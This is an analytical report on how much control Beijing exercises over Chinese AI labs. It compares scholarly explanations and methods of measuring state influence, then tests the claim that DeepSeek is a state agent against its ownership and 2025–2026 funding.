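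The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 fits this explanation poorly, since the state did enormous harm to companies it needed and gave them nothing in return. The retreat that followed is easier to explain, because Beijing had seen the damage the crackdown caused. A second crackdown on that scale, with no retreat, would suggest that the companies depend on Beijing much more than it depends on them.

### A promise not to release a model

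If Beijing promised that no Chinese lab would sell access to, or publish the weights of, a model that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own, these scholars' explanations would lead to different expectations about whether the promise would hold. None of them has addressed that exact case.

| Explanation | Compliance | Delay | Local evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-state capitalism | High, if the Party sees such models as a threat to itself | Short | Rare and harshly punished |
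| Fragmented authority | Patchy, unless top leaders keep pressing | Long, while agencies argue over the definition | Common where a lab is a province's favourite |
| Cycles of control | High at first, weaker after a foreign breakthrough | Short in a confident period, long in an anxious one | Grows as Beijing loses interest |
| Mutual dependence | High where labs helped write the rule and gained from it | Moderate, while labs bargain | Disguised as officially approved trials |

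Beijing could lose its leverage over a model if it acts only after a lab has published the weights. It was able to pull Didi's app from stores, but it cannot recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so it would probably need a new rule to stop a lab from posting weights on a foreign website.

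On the fragmented view, the trouble would start with that new rule, because each agency would have reasons to define the forbidden model differently. The Cyberspace Administration has experience checking models' output, the Ministry of State Security knows more about hacking, and the National Development and Reform Commission would worry about the cost to industry. Provinces would ask for exceptions for their own labs, and a lab whose model nearly met the definition could appeal to many officials.

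Party-state capitalism implies that Beijing could impose a rule faster, but the Party might stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model and then keep the model for its own use. Beijing would have kept the literal terms of its promise, yet Washington would have little reason to feel safer. If a forbidden model did come out, this theory would also make it more likely that Beijing had chosen to allow it. Putnam calls this voluntary defection, whereas a breach under fragmented authority would more probably be involuntary. Washington would want to punish a voluntary breach, but if the breach was involuntary, it might do better to help Beijing prevent another.

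In Singer and Sheehan's view, the date of the promise would matter as much as its wording. Beijing went from business as usual to softer rules within eight months of ChatGPT's release. If an American lab released a forbidden type of model, Chinese labs would have a strong case for being allowed to do the same. A promise that bound both countries would remove that reason to relax the rules, though a sharp economic slump could still weaken enforcement.

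Cheng and Lim's account suggests that the labs would ask for something in exchange, perhaps computing power or government contracts. They would also help draft the standard, as Chinese AI companies already do for other national standards. Evasion might then look legitimate, because a city could let its favourite lab offer the forbidden model to selected businesses in an innovation zone and call it a trial. Meituan flew its drones for about two years before it had national approval, and a trial that long would span several generations of AI models.

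### Where they agree

All four explanations place Chinese labs somewhere between an arm of the state and an independent company. They also support, to different degrees, the view that Beijing is better at stopping companies than at directing them. Lieberthal and Oksenberg describe a system in which many officials can block a project but few can push one through. Blanchette writes that state investment funds now make many bets and expect most to fail, which suggests that the government can't simply order a breakthrough. Singer and Sheehan point out that even during the crackdown, regulators could not enforce a rule requiring platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", because it was too vague. Cheng and Lim find that local governments pay AI companies to innovate because orders from above have limited effect.

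Western scholars agree most about Beijing's leverage when one company is about to do something that everyone can see. They agree less when many companies are involved and local officials are on their side. After Beijing launched its campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. That changed only when the central government sent in its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities.

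## Ways of measuring state influence over Chinese technology companies

Scholars disagree about Beijing's influence partly because they measure different things. An economist who adds up shareholdings may call a company private, while a security analyst who finds that it has an army contract calls it an arm of the state. Each method also misses some companies, often including AI labs.

### Tracing owners

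Chinese companies must register with the State Administration for Market Regulation and name their immediate owners, which are often companies with owners of their own. *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) traces the ownership of every registered company, about 37.5 million in 2019, back to final owners such as people or governments.

The method multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership. If a city owns half of a holding company that owns 40 percent of a lab, the city's share of the lab is 20 percent. Several chains can lead to the same owner, so Bai and colleagues calculated total shares with the formula Z = (I − X)⁻¹Y. X is a table of the shares that companies own in each other, Y is a table of the shares that final owners hold directly, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up chains of every length, and Z gives each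 final owner's total share in each company.

Another way to measure state influence is to look for joint ventures between private and state owners. A private owner is "directly connected" if it and a state owner each hold at least 10 percent of the same company, and "indirectly connected" if its only link to the state is through another private owner. The family behind the East Hope Group, a metals and animal feed business, held stakes in 236 companies. It owned 210 of them outright and shared only 14 with state owners, but those 14 made the family directly connected.

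By this test, 78 percent of the thousand largest private owners had some connection to the state in 2019. The share of all registered capital held by state-connected private owners rose from about 14 percent in 2000 to about 34 percent in 2019.

Bai and colleagues doubt that this is a state takeover. State owners hold only a small part of the private owners' businesses, and the share of capital that the state controls has fallen even faster than the share it owns. East Hope gained from its connections when a venture with a city-owned company let it into the alumina industry, which Beijing had reserved for a state-owned giant.

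The registry does not list the owners of foreign shareholders, a gap that matters for technology companies. Many Chinese internet companies also use a "variable interest entity", in which an offshore holding company controls the Chinese business through contracts without owning its shares. An analyst who relies on the registry would miss that control. Bai and colleagues identified state owners by matching names against a list of government departments. When they checked about 7,000 local government financing companies, this method counted only a quarter as state owners.

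The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, uses a simpler method for the biggest companies. *The private sector advances in China* (Huang and Véron, 2022) classifies a company as private if the state holds less than 10 percent of its shares, mixed if the state holds between 10 and 50 percent, and state-owned if the state holds more. It covers the Chinese companies in the Fortune Global 500, which ranks companies by revenue, and China's 100 largest listed companies by market value.

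Private companies made up 55.4 percent of the value of those 100 listed companies in mid-2021 and 33.5 percent in the first half of 2024. Their share had recovered to 40 percent by late 2025, largely because of technology companies in the AI boom, according to *China's private sector increases presence among top 100 listed companies*. This measure uses market prices, so it can change even when the state buys and sells nothing. The private share fell, for example, when investors sold Alibaba stock during the crackdown. The measure also excludes unlisted labs.

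### Golden shares

To find golden shares, researchers search the registry for stakes of about 1 percent held by funds tied to the internet regulator, usually in the subsidiary that holds a company's Chinese licences. They then check company filings for the rights attached to those stakes. Weibo has told American investors that its state shareholder holds a board seat and can veto some content decisions and some future financings.

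The size of a golden share is almost meaningless as a measure of state influence. A study that excludes stakes below 10 percent would miss every golden share, while a simple count would give a veto over news content the same weight as a veto over the whole business. Unlisted companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements, so an analyst may find a 1 percent stake without learning what rights it carries. The best-documented cases involve media and social networks, where Beijing's main concern is what people post. I know of no public evidence that a golden share has given an official a vote on the training of an AI model.

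### Party clauses in company charters

In 2015 China's leadership told state-owned companies to write the Party's role into their charters, and in 2017 officials published ten model clauses. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for such amendments between 2015 and 2018. They read each amended charter and recorded which of the ten clauses it contained.

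Some clauses are symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party's constitution. Others require the board to consult the party committee before major decisions, or let the Party nominate directors and managers. Nearly 6 percent of the private companies adopted at least one clause, although the policy did not apply to them. They mostly chose symbolic ones. Only 37 percent of the private adopters, or about 2 percent of all private companies in the sample, promised that the board would consult the party committee first, compared with 74 percent of the state-owned adopters.

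Lin and Milhaupt interpret private companies' adoption of party clauses mainly as a way to signal loyalty without giving the Party a real role in management. But a charter is a poor guide to the Party's influence inside a company. A company can have an active party cell that its charter doesn't mention, and state-owned companies had powerful party committees long before they amended their charters. The study also ended before any of China's five prominent AI start-ups existed. In December 2019 the leadership called on private companies to set up party organisations too, so a new count would probably find more clauses.

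### Guidance funds

A guidance fund uses public money to attract other investors into industries that the government favours. RIETI's *China in Transition* traces the idea to experiments with public venture capital in the 1980s and gives the funds' usual lifetime as 10 to 20 years. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that they had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. Nearly a quarter of the money they invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

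Researchers measure the reach of government funds by matching a list of them to the investors in each company's funding rounds. Martin Beraja and colleagues used this method in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) to compare government and private funds across China. They found that government funds invested in more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, but that these companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors also tended to follow government funds into a company. This suggests that a small public stake can steer a good deal of private money, which gives the state influence over an industry rather than over any one company's decisions.

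Analysts can't tell who chose a company just from seeing a government fund listed in its funding round. Wang describes a national fund that puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private managers usually run. Each layer adds its own conditions. For example, local officials often require a company to bring money back to the area, because they change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave.

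More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back an investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as listing its shares by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. An official who could decide whether to enforce such a clause would have far more power over a struggling founder than the size of the stake suggests. But private investors have the same clause and usually use it to get their money back.

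### From 79 percent to over 90 percent

Chen (2026) reported in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The share was 80 percent in 2022.

The figures come from Zerone, a Chinese data company. Its report with China Merchants Bank and the news service Cailianshe, *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025), gives the share for each year and total commitments. The last two columns below are calculated from those numbers.

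| Year | Total commitments (billion yuan) | State-linked share | State-linked money (billion yuan) | Other money (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,005 | 78.9% | 1,582 | 423 |
| 2022 | 1,573 | 80.0% | 1,258 | 315 |
| 2023 | 1,536 | 85.7% | 1,316 | 220 |
| 2024 | 1,275 | 88.8% | 1,132 | 143 |

The state's share rose until 2024 even though the state was committing less, because state-linked money fell by more than a quarter while other money fell by two-thirds. Wang attributes the fall in private investment to tensions with the United States, tighter Chinese rules on asset management and the crackdown on technology companies. Beijing helped to cause that fall, but this is different from acquiring stakes in companies.

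Zerone's later report on Hunan province, *领投未来 湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025), includes national figures for a narrower category, made up mainly of guidance funds and local governments' investment companies. Its share of total commitments rose from 52.5 percent in 2024 to 62.5 percent in the first eleven months of 2025. The total also grew, so this time governments were putting in more money.

The 62.5 and 90 percent figures differ mostly because they are based on different definitions. The 90 percent figure includes any institution the state controls, such as the investment arm of the bank ICBC, which committed 52.7 billion yuan in 2024. Other counts use other definitions, and Wang puts the state's share for 2024 at 82 percent.

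These figures cover money that institutions promised to funds in every industry, including roads and property, so they don't show that the state owns 90 percent of China's AI start-ups. Investors in such funds usually let the fund's manager choose the companies. The figures also leave out money that a start-up may raise directly from a company like Alibaba.

### Subsidies, contracts and political posts

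Accounting rules require listed companies to report government grants in their annual reports, so researchers can add them up. In *Red Ink* (2022), Gerard DiPippo and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies combined these figures with estimates of tax breaks, cheap loans and other support. They concluded that China spent at least 1.73 percent of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019. The method works better for a whole economy than for an unlisted lab, which publishes no annual report.

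Official labels are an unreliable substitute for the missing accounts. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, counted 12,756 "Little Giants", smaller companies that the industry ministry had selected as strategically important, but warned that it was hard to tell whether all of them had received money. Even when a grant is confirmed, an analyst would still need to know what the government could demand in return.

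Government purchases are better documented. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University searched more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than traditional defence firms. Luong gives the example of 4Paradigm, which won an army contract for software to support decisions and help people work with machines. Researchers also use police contracts, mostly to study facial recognition companies.

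Procurement databases don't include secret contracts, and even the public contracts don't show whether a supplier could have refused. Finding a lab that had turned down a military contract, and learning what happened to it next, would reveal more, but the databases don't record refusals.

The last common method is to check whether a company's leaders have held government or Party posts. Lin and Milhaupt call a company politically connected if its chief executive or any director has held such a post at or above division level, roughly the rank of a county leader. In a comment letter to American regulators, they described this test as standard in academic research. Private companies that met it were more likely to add Party clauses to their charters.

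A test based on directors' government ties treats someone who ran a county office twenty years ago the same as someone who still advises a minister. It also doesn't show whether the state is influencing the company or the company is influencing the state, since a founder with friends in government may be better able to resist an order. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, spent years on China's top political advisory body, where members submit policy proposals, and the post may have given him as much influence over officials as it gave them over him.

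### One company, three labels

Suppose a founder owns 60 percent of an invented lab called Lantern, private investors own 24 percent, guidance funds own 15 percent, and a fund tied to the internet regulator holds a 1 percent golden share. The lab also has a party cell that meets every week.

| Definition | What counts | Lantern's label |
|---|---|---|
| Actual controller, as Lin and Milhaupt use it | Whether the company reports a state body as its ultimate controller | Private |
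| Size of the state's stake, as the Peterson Institute uses it | 15 percent plus 1 percent | Mixed ownership |
| Any channel of influence, as in much of the American security debate | The golden share, the funds or the party cell | State-influenced |

The middle label also depends on how much of the guidance funds' money counts as the state's. Luong reports that the government typically supplies 20 to 30 percent of a guidance fund's target. If public money makes up a quarter of the funds that invested in Lantern, the state holds 3.75 percent through the funds and 1 percent through the golden share. That total of 4.75 percent would make Lantern private. But Luong adds that the funds' other investors are often state-owned companies and banks, and counting them could push the total back over 10 percent.

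The result of Bai and colleagues' test can also depend on how the money behind the 15 percent was divided among state owners. If one city had supplied all of it, Lantern's founder would be directly connected to the state. If three cities had each supplied a third, no state owner would reach 10 percent, and the founder could count as unconnected, even though the total amount of public money would be the same.

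The details that these labels leave out matter more for judging a promise of restraint. An analyst would want to know whether the golden share's veto covers new models or only content, whether the funds can demand their money back, and whether anyone in the party cell understands the training plans.

### Measuring obedience

The central weakness of these methods is that most of them count the channels through which officials could influence a company, and hardly any measure whether a company has obeyed an order against its own interest. A lab with state investors may build surveillance software because officials told it to, or because police forces pay well. Guidance funds also look for companies that already work on what the government wants, so a company may have shared its state investors' goals before they invested.

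Counting the channels of state influence can also understate control. A company with no state shareholder, party clause or government contract would score zero, but it may still obey the state at once because its founder remembers what happened to Jack Ma.

A better test would start with a government order that would cost companies money to obey. Researchers would record when officials issued it and compare how companies with and without state ties behaved before and after, preferably using data that the companies did not supply. Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale was costly and had a clear result, but one case can't show how companies usually behave or whether state shareholdings make a difference.

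Lin and Milhaupt's study comes closer to measuring state influence, because state-owned companies were required to amend their charters. More than three years after the policy began, about 10 percent of them had not done so. Companies with large outside shareholders, or with more layers of ownership between them and the state, were less likely to comply.

This shows that even state ownership doesn't guarantee obedience, though I don't think all of the missing 10 percent were defiant. Chinese law requires two-thirds of shareholders' votes to amend a charter. After Tianjin Real Estate Development lost such a vote in January 2017, the agency that oversees state-owned companies temporarily suspended amendments at companies where the state owned less than two-thirds of the shares, so some companies had official permission to wait. Tianjin Real Estate tried again in May, and the amendment passed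 almost unanimously.

Video games offer a test of state influence over private companies. In 2019 Beijing limited children to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about 7 billion hours of play across many games in China and found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen. Their data did not record players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children.

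In 2021 Beijing tightened its limit on minors' online gaming to about three hours a week. Tencent, China's largest games company, then reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of the time people spent on its games in China that September, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. These are Tencent's own figures, and some children borrow adults' accounts. If the figures are roughly right, Tencent complied quickly while under close watch, but complying cost it little because minors brought in little of its revenue.

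Purchases of advanced chips would be a harder test of state influence. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Many Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips for training, so obeying could slow their best work. State shareholdings would look unimportant if companies with and without them cut their purchases equally, but the ownership data would deserve more weight if companies with state investors cut more. American export rules also limit what these companies can buy, and they can rent computing power abroad, so a fall in orders would not be conclusive evidence of state influence.

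### The same measures in America

A Chinese researcher who applied these methods to American labs would get odd results. The ownership study would be harder to begin than it was in China, because the United States has no public national register of who owns private companies.

Where ownership data exist, they could make American finance look surprisingly state-led. Public pension funds are among the largest investors in American private equity, and a definition as broad as Zerone's might count their investments as state money. In 2025 the American government also took a golden share in U.S. Steel and bought just under 10 percent of Intel. Intel would barely qualify as private under the Peterson Institute's classification.

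Contracts and political posts would link the American labs to the state more directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so all four would count as military suppliers. OpenAI would also pass Lin and Milhaupt's test of political connection, because Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined its board in 2024. Party clauses have no American equivalent, so a score that included them would make Chinese companies look more state-linked even if officials in both countries had the same practical power.

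Export rules would not appear in any of these counts, because they apply to a company whether or not the government has invested in it or bought anything from it. Yet the US government used them to take Anthropic's strongest models off the market in 2026. A researcher counting channels of state influence would have ranked Anthropic among the most state-linked American labs because it had a Pentagon contract and engineers inside the NSA, but the company refused to lift its restrictions on military use.

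## DeepSeek as a test of the state-agent claim

DeepSeek is a good test of whether Chinese labs act for the state, because its ties to the state changed a lot in under two years. DeepSeek had no outside investors in March 2025, when an American rival called it "state-controlled". By November 2026 it had taken almost 30 billion yuan, more than $4 billion, from state institutions.

### A lab inside a hedge fund

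Liang Wenfeng made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades using computer models. High-Flyer already had much of the equipment when it set up DeepSeek as a separate research company in 2023. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) quotes a High-Flyer co-founder who said in 2020 that the fund had spent 100 million yuan on hardware. Liang also reportedly bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US government banned their sale to China.

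Until 2026, DeepSeek's only source of funding was its parent company, High-Flyer, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The state was hardly favoring High-Flyer, since Chinese regulators tightened the rules on its main business, computer-driven trading, in 2024.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The same day, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked entrepreneurs, scientists and others for comments on his annual work report. Officials had therefore noticed Liang before R1 caused American technology shares to fall a week later.

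Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) presents the meeting as evidence of those ties. The American-funded broadcaster also noted that High-Flyer had become a "National High-tech Enterprise" in 2023, which brings tax breaks and access to research subsidies, and inferred that DeepSeek had support "at the highest level". But hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have that status. Liang's invitation to the meeting shows that Beijing valued him, or wanted people to think so, but not that he took instructions. Sam Altman appeared beside President Trump at the White House the next day, and that doesn't show that OpenAI took instructions either.

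### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office on 13 March 2025 about the administration's planned AI policy. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also wrote that DeepSeek used people's data to train systems "for the CCP's use".

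Alongside these charges, Lehane cited the Chinese laws that require companies to hand over user data, but he cited no state shareholding in DeepSeek, payment to it or order directing it. The laws support his warning about what the Party could do, but they would make DeepSeek "state-controlled" only in a sense that applies equally to every company in China.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the accusation. DeepSeek was giving away a model that performed about as well as one OpenAI charged for. If officials accepted that DeepSeek was state-controlled, they would have a security reason to remove this competitor. In the same letter, Lehane asked the government to help American companies win market share in friendly countries, to encourage bans there on Chinese models that posed privacy or security risks, and to shield American labs from state-level laws.

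DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly, but others did. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* points out that there was no direct evidence that the Chinese government controlled DeepSeek. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's manifesto* (2025) calls the argument an "increasingly tiresome trope" already used against Huawei and TikTok.

### The House report

A month later the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a fuller case, but its findings on ownership undercut OpenAI's claim. The committee found that a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owned 99 percent of DeepSeek and that Liang controlled the partnership through a majority stake.

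The committee tied DeepSeek to the state through looser links. The company is based in a state-subsidised technology district in Hangzhou and has ties to a state-backed research institute called Zhejiang Lab, and its founder, Liang, had a university teacher who worked on drone swarms. Brazil, who presents much of the same evidence, adds that most of the teacher's work was on civilian technology such as self-driving vehicles. The teacher's earliest paper with Liang, from 2011, was about tracking a target with a camera. A Hangzhou founder with a good engineering degree could easily have all of these links without receiving an order from the state.

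Some claims about DeepSeek became stronger as people repeated them. Brazil quotes a 2021 plan for Hangzhou's AI industry that promises to follow Xi Jinping Thought, as Chinese government plans routinely do. The committee's report applied the phrase to the technology district. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), applied it to DeepSeek's owner, which it called "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought". The press release also claimed that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed more than 85 percent of all its responses, but the original finding was 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive topics.

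The committee's main spying charge was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored data in China, and security researchers had found code linking its login page to China Mobile. But the committee conceded that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed". If the charge is true, Chinese intelligence may be able to read users' conversations. That would be serious for those users, but it would not give Chinese officials any influence over DeepSeek's research.

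South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve security and the user experience, and had since stopped. China's foreign ministry had already denied that the government requires companies to collect data illegally.

The House report's best evidence of state direction is censorship. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In this case, the state does decide what a product may tell its users. But the same rules bind every public chatbot in China, and a lab can obey them by filtering answers after training. The committee went much further than this evidence when it wrote that DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic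 interests".

The report also accused DeepSeek of distilling American models and of using Nvidia chips that American rules ban from export to China. If DeepSeek did smuggle chips, that would show it was willing to break American law, but not that it does what the Chinese government wants.

### Claims of military help

The most serious allegations against DeepSeek come from a senior State Department official who spoke anonymously to Reuters in June 2025 (carried by NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond letting the army download free models. According to the official, the company had provided technology services to military research institutions and was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus.

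The official's main evidence was that procurement records of the Chinese army and defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify this. Even an accurate count could include requests for software that runs DeepSeek's free model but is supplied by another company. A contract signed by DeepSeek, or an engineer sent to an army laboratory, would be much better evidence.

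The official also said that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get American chips, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Nvidia replied that its own review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had some banned chips. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips or its handling of data, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not comment.

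Even if the official was right, the word "willingly" fits poorly with the state-agent claim, because it suggests that the company wanted the business or shared the army's aims.

The House committee had made a related claim in April 2025, when *The Select* (2025) described Chinese military research institutes using DeepSeek's tools to generate code and write in foreign languages. Anyone who downloads the models can do the same. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited documents from Nvidia when he wrote that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). If helping to improve a model that the military later uses makes a company an agent of the Chinese state, Nvidia would be one too.

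### Passports and Huawei chips

Two news reports from 2025 are better evidence of state influence because they describe officials asking DeepSeek to accept a disadvantage. Both rely on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to either.

In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. It also reported that the Zhejiang provincial government was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. If so, officials had begun to treat DeepSeek's staff and shares as too important for China to lose, and were using their power to stop a company from acting. It is less clear who decided to collect the passports, since a nervous employer might do so without being told.

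In August the Financial Times reported that, after R1's success, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but the chips kept causing problems. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The attempt delayed the model's release.

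I find this the most revealing episode of 2025. The state wanted DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, which would hurt its research, and the company put substantial resources into trying. That counts in favour of the state-agent claim, because it shows that officials could influence an important technical decision. But Huawei's chips weren't good enough, so DeepSeek chose chips that worked, and no public punishment followed.

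### The money of 2026

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. People had expected a large state chip fund to lead the round instead. The internet company Tencent reportedly invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

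The terms were unusual. According to 智东西, a Chinese technology site summarising reporting by The Information, most investors had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and wait five years to sell unless DeepSeek listed its shares sooner. The only exception was a national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly and kept its votes.

That billion yuan was about 2 percent of the round but bought only about 0.28 percent of the company, according to company registry data reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). That share is consistent with reports of DeepSeek's value after the round, which range from about 330 billion yuan to Jiang's figure of 400 billion. At 350 billion, 1 billion yuan buys 0.29 percent.

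The state's part in the October round was much larger. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. They supplied about 28.5 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, or 27 percent. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the broker Citic Securities took part, and the national AI fund added another 1 billion yuan.

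The table shows who held DeepSeek's shares after this round, according to registry records reported in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). The right-hand column draws on the House report for Ningbo Cheng'en and on 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026) for the two partnerships that hold the outside investors' money.

| Shareholder, November 2026 | Share of DeepSeek | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
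| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership (October investors) | 17.27% | A company that Liang 99% owns |
| Hangzhou Chengli partnership (June investors) | 7.04% | The same company |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The state |

Liang therefore runs the entities that hold 99.6 percent of the shares, though IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates his own economic interest at 67.42 percent.

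State institutions have an economic interest of roughly 5 percent in DeepSeek. That is 27 percent of the 17.4 percent stake DeepSeek issued in the October round, plus what remains of the national fund's first purchase. Most of it is held through the partnership that Liang's company manages. China Mobile supplied 7.65 percent of the partnership's money, which amounts to about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. In April 2025 the House committee had to infer a connection between DeepSeek and China Mobile from code on a login page, but eighteen months later China Mobile was an investor.

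Liang appears to have dictated the terms. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that DeepSeek vetted investors, gave them little information and told those who wanted better conditions that there was almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred them from investing through such a partnership. Apart from the national fund, state institutions seem to have had to accept the terms or stay out, like other investors.

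### What 0.39 percent can do

Chinese company law gives small shareholders few ways to influence a company like DeepSeek. Changing its charter normally takes two-thirds of the votes, and calling a special shareholders' meeting takes a tenth. The national fund holds 0.39 percent, so it can do neither and cannot block anything Liang wants.

Like any shareholder in this type of Chinese company, the fund may read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the financial reports, and may ask to inspect the accounts. It could learn how much DeepSeek spends on computing, and a sudden jump might suggest a very large training run. The accounts would not show what the model could do or whether engineers had tested it for dangerous abilities.

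A private agreement could give the fund more power than its votes do, such as a veto over a foreign sale. Golden shares work this way, but nobody has published evidence of such an agreement at DeepSeek. The stake may also matter because of who owns it. Liang will probably answer if the fund's managers call, but he would probably have answered a call from a senior official before the fund bought any shares.

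### Stopping, directing and seeing DeepSeek

In early 2025 Beijing already had great power to restrict DeepSeek's public activities. It could have removed the chatbot from app stores or kept Liang from leaving the country, though it could not recall R1's published weights. Stopping a training run would also have been harder than stopping a product launch, since DeepSeek was using High-Flyer's money and computers and needed no investor's approval.

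By late 2026 the Chinese state's power to stop DeepSeek had grown, mainly because the company had more to lose. Liu reports that DeepSeek is said to be preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027. Regulators can refuse or delay a listing, and without one, DeepSeek's investors may have to wait years for their money. Ant Group's cancelled share offering would remind the company and its investors of that risk.

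Beijing's power to direct DeepSeek has grown less. It controlled what the chatbot could tell the public at both dates, and in 2025 it pushed the company to try Huawei's chips. Yet Nvidia's prices shaped DeepSeek's plans in 2026. According to 智东西, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target for the October round partly because the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. This suggests that DeepSeek still expected to need American chips a year after officials urged it to use Chinese ones.

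There is also no public sign that the new state investors choose what DeepSeek researches. Jiang reports that Liang told investors in May 2026 that the company's only interest was making its models more intelligent. The alleged military work might change this assessment, but only if the army could require DeepSeek to do it.

Beijing's power to see inside DeepSeek was the weakest of the three in early 2025, when the company had no state shareholder. Regulators assessed its public chatbot but learned little about unreleased models. The national fund can now inspect DeepSeek's accounts, and state telecoms companies may learn more if they work with it. But investors received little information. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek passed requests from a police project to Claude. If it did, the police probably didn't know.

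I expect Beijing could keep a promise that DeepSeek would not release a certain kind of model. I am less confident that it could keep one about training runs unless it also put inspectors or monitoring equipment in the data centres.

### Becoming a national asset

The order of events suggests that success brought DeepSeek closer to the state. The reported travel limits, the investor screening, the pressure to use Huawei's chips and all direct state investment came after R1. In February 2025, Liang also attended a meeting with other entrepreneurs in Beijing at Xi Jinping's invitation. A company that China's leaders present as proof of the country's progress may find it very difficult to move abroad or sell to a foreign buyer, and the outcome of the Manus sale shows that Beijing enforces such limits.

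DeepSeek might have taken the same state money even if no official had ever called it a national champion, because it needed enormous sums for computing and much of the large-scale capital in China belongs to state institutions. State-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the money committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, so a 27 percent state share of one round is not obviously high, although the two figures measure different things.

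DeepSeek's status may have helped Liang resist the state. So many investors wanted a share of the company that he could offer state-owned companies a stake without voting rights, and several accepted. Officials also have more to lose from damaging a company whose success they have celebrated. I think DeepSeek depends more on the state's goodwill than it did in early 2025, but the state has gained little formal say in how Liang runs it. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" was unsupported when Lehane wrote it and still overstates the public evidence.

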